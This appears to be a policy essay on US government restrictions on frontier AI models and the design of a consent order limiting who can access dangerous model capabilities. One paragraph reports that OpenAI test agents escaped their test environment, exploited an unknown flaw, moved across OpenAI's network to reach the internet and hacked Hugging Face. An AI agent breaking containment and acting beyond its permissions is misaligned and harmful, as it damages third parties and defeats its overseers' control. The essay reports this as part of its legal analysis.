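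Anthropic might have done much of this anyway. It had limited Mythos 5 to selected partners from the start, and it described the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. An earlier agreement already gave the government access to Anthropic's major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against arbitrary decisions. The new filter is the clearest change the restrictions produced.

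Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to settle. Bove (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to go public, and that investors would worry about the government being able to switch off its products.

### What a consent order would have added

No judge approved the deal or supervises it. If Commerce accuses Anthropic of breaking a promise, Commerce also decides whether the accusation is true. It can act without a breach, because Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic could challenge a new requirement in court, but its models would probably be offline during the case.

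The known terms cover "future models" but have no end date. Anthropic's obligations last as long as Commerce considers them useful. By contrast, most FTC orders expire, and a seller under a consent decree can ask a judge to change it.

The public knows the terms from a company announcement and passages that reporters quoted, not from a single document that both sides signed. The differences between the two versions are therefore harder to resolve, and customers, competitors and members of Congress cannot tell what would count as a breach by Anthropic.

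There is no known schedule of penalties for breaking a commitment. The only reported sanction is a renewed licence requirement, which is too severe for a minor failure. If Anthropic reported a misuse pattern two weeks late, Commerce would have to ignore the delay or risk another worldwide shutdown. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) criticises the government for lacking proportionate remedies. The ban on ZTE had the same weakness.

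The reported terms do not include an outside monitor either. Government testers can examine a model before release, which gives them better access than most regulators had in earlier cases. But they depend on Anthropic to report what its customers do afterwards.

### OpenAI's vetted customers

On June 26, the day Lutnick approved the list for Mythos 5, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of customers. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but it said that, at the government's request, it was starting with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

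That wording leaves it unclear whether officials approved each customer or only received their names. News reports described the customers as vetted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, clearly thought the government had helped choose them. He said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI also said such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

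By July 8 the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. OpenAI does not appear to have received a letter like Anthropic's. The government apparently got it to restrict its customers by request alone, two weeks after OpenAI had seen what could happen to a company that refused such a request.

The delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 suggests that officials had a wider concern about powerful models, though they treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic. Some observers saw the June letter to Anthropic as retaliation, because the Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in 2026 after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public celebration of the letter encouraged that view.

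A list of approved customers is easier to enforce than a ban on a class of buyers. An outsider who found that Clearview had a private customer would have to work out whether an exception applied, whereas Lutnick's June 26 letter barred any customer not on the list. But whoever writes the list can give some businesses a large advantage over their competitors. A bank with Mythos 5 can look for weaknesses in its systems weeks before a rival that the government left out. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and critics told Reuters that the choice of "trusted" organisations was unfair and opaque.

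### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed an order on early access ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), government agencies had 60 days to set up two things. They had to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide what counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

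- ask whether a model it is developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not before the public launch, and the order sets no length for the partner stage. A developer that allowed the full 30 days and then gave its partners another month would delay the public launch by two months.

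The order also states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing of AI models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concluded that the government had no veto over launches and that developers kept control of their timing. But the clause only prevents officials from using the framework to justify licensing. The order leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact, including export controls, so Commerce could restrict Anthropic's models ten days later without violating it.

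The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to join or the government defined covered models too narrowly. Developers were willing to join at first. In early August the White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the companies that attended agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

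The White House did not publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three people familiar with the discussions, who said only participating companies would get the details. Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold, but that does not justify hiding who qualifies as a trusted partner or how to appeal. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep the tests classified but publish a simple screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

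### Who chooses the first users

In July CNBC reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would let the government decide which partners get early access to new models. According to a summary by Quartz (2026), companies would need government approval before bringing partners into a launch. Until then Anthropic had chosen Glasswing's members itself, and OpenAI had run a similar group called Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported that both membership lists now required government approval.

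The White House denied this. An official said the administration does not approve releases by private companies and that any engagement with them is voluntary. The official added, "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer knows what happened to Anthropic. It warns that a president could secretly give one political party's committee early access before an election, or hold back one company's model while releasing a competitor's. But it accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

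The critics' account fits the known events better. Anthropic had no choice in June, and OpenAI publicly regretted a limit it had accepted at the government's request. If companies alone decided when to launch, OpenAI would not have needed clearance in July. The official's denial may still be literally true if no rule requires approval and companies seek it to avoid trouble. The claims about Gold Eagle are less certain because they rest on unnamed sources and the framework's text is secret.

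Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, viewed the June settlement more favourably. He told Reuters it showed there was now a process for US models, but he questioned how officials would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards. A list of approved customers for Mythos 5 does not limit access to those models.

### Access and compliance since June

Anthropic had said that expanding Glasswing would give 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos. On July 2, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the administration were continuing the expansion, but it also described the administration as blocking allies from the most powerful models, so foreign partners could not count on getting Mythos. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. Conner's *The Many Open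 Questions* (2026) still listed that question as unresolved in mid-October, when the framework remained unpublished.

Anthropic attended the August meeting and agreed to the framework along with other companies, which is some evidence that it followed through on its promise to work towards common standards. Its other commitments are much harder to check from outside. Officials know whether Anthropic has given them early access to a new model, but only Anthropic knows whether it has reported all the misuse it has found. Because the known terms do not require public reports, outsiders would probably learn of a breach only if Commerce announced one, a reporter obtained another letter or the models went offline again.

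## What an order limiting access to a powerful AI model would need

No judge supervises the commitments that Anthropic made to the Commerce Department in June 2026. A consent order would add a judge's supervision, but it has to settle a real dispute, so only someone with a legal claim against a developer can negotiate one. Several plaintiffs had claims pending against AI developers by December 2026, but most of them object to how the companies test or advertise their models, and few object to whom the companies serve.

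### Who could obtain an order now

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED, they exploited a previously unknown software flaw and moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack, seeking remedies that include abatement, which means removing a public danger. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

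No customer took part in the attack, so restricting customers would not have prevented it. But a settlement could still cover access. California calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), and New York City used the same theory to put gun dealers under supervision. A decree must fall within the general scope of the complaint. California stresses in its complaint that OpenAI's models can find new vulnerabilities and carry out cyberattacks by themselves, so a limit on who may use that ability would arguably qualify, but a general limit on who may use ChatGPT probably would not.

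Florida's complaint of June 1 asks a state court to declare the sale of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance, restrict the collection of data from children under 13 and impose penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation. It does not ask the court to bar any customers. On September 28, however, the state requested a temporary injunction that would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Florida's attorney general argues that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*). The court does not appear to have ruled.

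Florida contends in its motion that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." If so, OpenAI might accept a negotiated version. But a company can sincerely want rules for its whole industry and still refuse to be the only one bound by them.

Two other suits have less to do with access. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe when the chatbot had encouraged delusions and given dangerous medical advice, Tech Policy Press reported. An order settling these claims would probably focus on honest warnings and protections for children. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit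 Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

The nonprofits want to stop new models, not sales of existing ones. Their suit is still interesting as a route to a consent order because it names five competitors, and Smith & Wesson's agreement failed partly because its competitors had not signed. The suit's weakness is that California's law on unfair business practices requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice, which will be hard to show for harm that has not yet happened.

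Other states have made demands without suing. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states on August 4. *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Arámburo and Khanna, 2026) reports that the states told the company to stop the testing that led to the attack until it could show that it had control. The letter has no legal force of its own, but its signatories would be natural parties to a joint settlement.

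### The man whom a judge kept off ChatGPT

A San Francisco court has already ordered a developer to refuse service to one person. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI as Jane Doe, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of an ex-boyfriend who was stalking her. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application* (2026) requested an order requiring OpenAI to deny the man access to all its products, check that he had not opened new accounts, and notify Doe if he tried to use ChatGPT. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). It is unclear whether the ban continued after the hearing.

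The judge issued an emergency order, not a consent order, although OpenAI had agreed to suspend the account before the ruling. Doe's lawyers were right to ask for more than the suspension of one account, because a banned user can open another in minutes.

They allege that OpenAI's automated system had earlier banned the man, in August 2025, for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that OpenAI upheld the ban on appeal, then restored his access the next day and apologised. If that is accurate, screening failed because a person restored access to a dangerous user the software had correctly flagged.

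### OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California

OpenAI already has one negotiated agreement about safety. When it reorganised its for-profit business in October 2025, it needed California's attorney general, who oversees the state's charities, not to object. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists concessions the state won on using charitable assets, putting safety first and staying in California. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, the agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Delaware's attorney general, who negotiated with OpenAI at the same time, said the committee could halt a release.

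The known terms do not restrict customers, and the committee belongs to the company it reviews. The agreement also gave California no easy remedy after the July attack. The state opened an investigation and then filed a new suit, and the title page of its complaint lists violations of unfair competition and nuisance laws, not a breach of the agreement. California also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. An order giving the state a standing right to inspect would have avoided that dispute or at least shortened it.

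### A model order

The terms below are for a hypothetical order against one developer. They apply to "covered access", meaning access to a model with an ability the parties have agreed to restrict. For example, the order could cover models that score above a set level on an agreed test of cyberattack ability. Most of the developer's customers would never need covered access.

| Clause | Draft term | What a monitor could verify |
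|---|---|---|
| Barred customers | The developer may not give covered access, paid or free, to anyone on a list, or to anyone it should know is acting for them. It may not publish the model's weights. Those listed get notice and may ask the court to remove them. | Whether a listed name has an account and whether the weights are public, but not who is behind a convincing false name |
| Identity checks | Before granting covered access, the developer confirms who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the model for, using a source the customer does not control. It repeats the check every year. | Whether each file contains the evidence, and whether testers posing as barred customers get in |
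| Resellers and cloud platforms | The developer may supply only resellers that make the same checks, name each end customer to the monitor and allow test purchases. | Contracts, customer lists and the results of test purchases, but not a customer who quietly shares a login |
| Logs | The developer records the account, time, volume and any safety warning for every covered request, and keeps the text of requests that triggered a warning. | Whether the logs are complete, by sending known requests and then looking for them |
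| Monitor | The court appoints the monitor, sets the fee that the developer pays and alone can dismiss the monitor. A public report appears every year. | Whether the report appeared and what the court removed from it |
| Penalties | The developer pays a fixed sum for each barred account for each day of access. The sum doubles if the developer should have found the breach and did not report it. | The number of accounts and days, if the logs are sound |
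| Term | The order lasts five years, plus one year for each proven breach. A restriction ends early once a model that anyone can download matches the restricted ability. | Dates and test scores |
| Successor models | The order covers any model that reaches the agreed score, whatever its name. The monitor tests each new model before release. | Scores, but not dangerous abilities that the test misses |

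A duty to use "reasonable" screening would be easier to negotiate than these terms but much harder to enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required a medical laboratory to overhaul its data security to a reasonable standard, because the order did not name any specific act the lab had to do or stop doing. MoneyGram's order had the same flaw where it called for "appropriate steps". The FTC has written more detailed orders since *LabMD*.

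The reseller clause is necessary because cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models, and the developer may not know who the customers are. A court order does not bind a reseller that is merely careless, so the developer has to pass the duties on by contract. The clause still provides no way to detect an employee of an approved firm who runs requests for someone else, as police did for colleagues in cities that had banned face recognition.

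Logs pose a privacy risk that records of pill or gun sales do not. People tell chatbots about their health, their families and their employers' secrets, and in the Doe case a court gave one man's chat history to his opponent's lawyers within days. Keeping the text of only those requests that trigger a warning reduces that risk. But when the filter misses a request, the log shows only an account name and a time, so the monitor has to test the filter directly.

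### What screening would miss

Suppose the developer has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to barred customers. Screening that catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones would stop 90 barred accounts and miss 10. It would also flag about 10,000 legitimate accounts, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to a barred customer.

Someone has to review those flags, which would take one person about 84 weeks at 20 minutes each. A reviewer who finds that almost every flagged customer is innocent will also come to expect innocence, which may be why OpenAI restored the account in the Doe case.

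A government laboratory with front companies and genuine-looking papers probably has a better chance of being one of the ten who get through than an impulsive individual does. Barred customers can also apply again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, someone who tries five times has a 41% chance of getting in.

Screening works much better if it applies only to covered access. Suppose 5,000 customers ask for the restricted ability and all 100 barred customers are among them. The same checks wrongly flag 49 legitimate customers instead of 10,000, and 90 of the 139 flagged accounts belong to barred customers. Ten barred customers still get through, but a reviewer could now spend a day on each flagged account. A short list of approved organisations, like the one for Mythos 5 in June, narrows access further but also shuts out many harmless users.

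### When a penalty deters

A penalty F deters a seller only if F multiplied by p, the chance of detection, exceeds G, the gain from barred sales:

F × p > G

If barred sales would earn a developer $2 million and the chance of detection is 10%, a $10 million penalty is too low, because the expected penalty is only $1 million. The penalty would have to exceed $20 million, or $4 million if a monitor raises the chance of detection to 50%. Paying for better detection is usually wiser than raising the penalty, because a very large sanction may not last. The government soon lifted the one it imposed on ZTE.

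A developer may be more tempted to loosen its checks for everyone to avoid losing legitimate customers than to keep barred ones. If each account in the screening example costs $100 a month, the ten barred customers who get through bring in $12,000 a year, while the 10,000 legitimate customers whom the system flags bring in $12 million. The FTC's maximum penalty for a failure that continues all year is about $19.4 million, so the expected penalty exceeds $12 million only if the chance of detection is above about 62%. If screening were limited to covered access, the revenue at risk from the 49 flagged customers would be under $60,000 a year, and a modest penalty would be enough.

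The formula assumes that a company carefully weighs gains against penalties as a single decision-maker. But ZTE's managers risked the whole company to spare colleagues a reprimand and a bonus cut, so an order should also require a named executive to certify compliance, as Facebook's second FTC order does.

### Who could monitor

Independent evaluators now work inside two leading AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

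These evaluators have better access than most outsiders who checked compliance in earlier cases. METR's staff can check for themselves, whereas PwC could approve Facebook's privacy controls largely on the company's word. The evaluators are also among the few people able to apply the successor clause, which depends on measuring what an unreleased model can do.

But the evaluators work by agreement with the developers, who could let an arrangement lapse after an unwelcome report unless the contract provides otherwise. Neither announcement requires the evaluators to report to a court or regulator. METR works inside both companies, so it can compare them, but it also has more to lose if one of them shuts it out. A court appointment would remove most of this pressure. The order could also adopt BIS's rule that barred ZTE from hiring anyone from its coordinator's team for five years, and let the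 judge, instead of the developer, make the final decision on redactions.

Testing models also takes different skills from investigating customers, and an evaluator who can measure a model's hacking ability may not know how to spot a shell company. New York City used private investigators with hidden cameras, and a monitor for covered access would need people like that to apply under false names and buy through resellers. The court could appoint two monitors, or appoint one and let it hire the other.

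### Rival models, intermediaries and copies

A barred customer can go to a developer that has not signed a consent order, or download an open-weight model. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot has since published the weights, so no one can now cut off a particular user's access to the model.

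An order against one American developer can only delay access to an ability that others are close to matching. A delay of some months is still useful if banks, hospitals and software makers use it to find and fix their weaknesses. The draft ends the restriction once the ability is freely available, because the restriction no longer delays access. To reduce the disadvantage of signing first, the order could copy the term in Meta's 2026 judgment that tightens the limits on Meta when competitors accept similar ones.

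Foreign buyers can hide behind a local company, as the Chinese military university did with Cadence. The order does not bind the front company, and a patient one will pass an identity check. The developer is more likely to notice it after the sale. For example, a firm that claimed to test the security of small shops but probed power-station software at night would stand out in the logs. Export law can fill the gap in the consent order because it also makes the intermediary liable.

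Distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers, is harder to stop because each request can be harmless on its own. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). A copier with 1,000 accounts, each sending 1,000 requests a day, collects a million answers daily while every account looks like an ordinary business. A cap on each account would fail in the same way that separate limits from each supplier fail when a pharmacy buys from several.

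The remedy in the opioid settlement was a shared clearinghouse, and AI developers could report payment details and unusual patterns to a similar one. It would need a neutral operator and narrow rules on use, because competitors who pool information about customers can also use it to divide the market. Even then, it would mostly slow copying, because an order against the original developer cannot recover answers that a rival has already collected.

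### Challenges based on free speech

In the Doe case, OpenAI argued that cutting a person off from ChatGPT entirely would violate the First Amendment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026). The company relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Law professor Eugene Volokh, who writes the blog, thought the procedure raised serious concerns because the court restricted the man's access without hearing him, and he was not a party to the case. OpenAI could have banned him on its own without any constitutional problem.

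A consent order falls between those two situations. The developer can give up its own objections but not its customers'. A customer could argue, under *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), that the state had pressured the developer into silencing them. That decision held that officials may not coerce private firms into punishing speech on the officials' behalf.

Barthold (2026) makes a broader case against such restrictions in *AI + 1A*, arguing that the First Amendment protects a model's answers because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because developers make editorial decisions when they choose training data and guardrails. On this view, almost any limit on who may use a model restricts speech. Courts have not settled the question. A woman whose husband died in the shooting at Florida State University argues in her suit that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's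 conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

Barthold's argument is stronger against a ban on all use by a class of people, like Florida's proposed bar on minors, than against a limit on one function. A program that breaks into a hospital's computers does more than express an idea, and a customer denied that function could still ask the model about anything else. In August 2026 Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to block California's rules on personalised feeds, finding that YouTube, TikTok and Meta had not shown a likely violation of the First Amendment. That early ruling concerned feeds, so it offers only modest support for limiting access to an AI model. The draft order reduces the First Amendment risk by covering only one ability and giving listed customers notice and a hearing.

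### Federal pressure and short-lived models

States are the most likely source of an order, but the federal government opposes state regulation of AI. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Suits under ordinary consumer protection and nuisance law are harder to challenge, because those laws apply to every business. Florida's complaint against OpenAI expressly disclaims any federal claim, and in September 2026 a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

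A state order could still put a developer in conflict with the federal government if it barred sales to a customer that a federal agency wanted the developer to serve. The model order should therefore exempt federal agencies, as Clearview's does, and yield to any federal licence. Federal officials might also punish a developer for accepting limits, as the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic suggests. Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a judge blocked a presidential directive against the company that arose from the same dispute. That preliminary ruling protected limits Anthropic had chosen for itself, and it is less clear that limits under a state order would get the same protection.

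An order can also outlast the model that prompted it. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 to selected customers in June. An order naming GPT-5.4 would have stopped covering OpenAI's flagship within weeks, but with the FTC's usual twenty-year term it would run until 2046. Tying the restriction to a test score avoids this problem, but developers can train for a known test, and the test will become outdated. The order should let the monitor propose a new test each year and have the judge rule on the proposal if the developer objects. This process should be in the original order because *Rufo* makes it hard to modify a decree later over a change that the parties foresaw.

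### Settlement or statute

Privacy law has an old dispute over whether regulators should make rules through settlements. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) observed that almost all of the FTC's privacy cases had ended in settlements, leaving hardly any court decisions, yet companies and their lawyers studied the settlements like precedents. They argued that the result worked like common law, which judges build up case by case. In their account, the FTC had been fairly consistent and had moved gradually from holding companies to their own promises towards general standards. If they are right, a first order on access to a frontier model would influence every developer's lawyers.

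Critics reply that common law gets its authority from judges who hear both sides and explain their decisions. Hurwitz (2016), in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law*, objected that settlements lack this process. A company may settle a weak case against it because litigation is expensive, as Holyoak argued about Rytr, and outsiders may then mistake the settlement for a statement of the law. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court found consent orders of little use for learning what the law requires, but held that the FTC's published complaints could help give companies fair notice.

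The public also has little say, since the FTC invites comments only after the bargaining is over. State settlements may not offer even that.

Solove and Hartzog describe well how companies behave, but the critics' argument is stronger when applied to access to powerful models. A privacy order mostly protects people who are absent from the negotiations, whereas an access order restricts absent people, including legitimate researchers and small firms that the screening flags by mistake. An access order's value as precedent is also fragile, since two commissioners were enough to set aside Rytr's order.

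A licensing statute would address several of these objections. It would bind developers that have broken no law and have no reason to settle, and legislators would have to defend the list of restricted abilities in public. It could also set up a clearinghouse that no developer could leave. No current US law creates such a system for AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit whom they can sell to. Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and monitors for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. His proposal would impose liability after the harm rather than require a licence beforehand.

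Large companies can afford to apply for a licence more easily than new ones can, and an agency that can refuse licences can also favour its friends. Licences also have to be enforced. Opioid distributors needed a federal registration throughout the years when they were filling suspicious orders, and the DEA came to use its power to suspend registrations immediately much less often.

Speed is the main advantage of a consent order. Two Georgia gun shops accepted a special master within two months of New York's suit, while Congress has not yet passed a general law on frontier models. California could negotiate terms with OpenAI in 2027 and learn within a year or two how many legitimate customers the screening turns away and whether undercover testers get through. Legislators could then use those results to write a statute, if the order requires the monitor to publish them.
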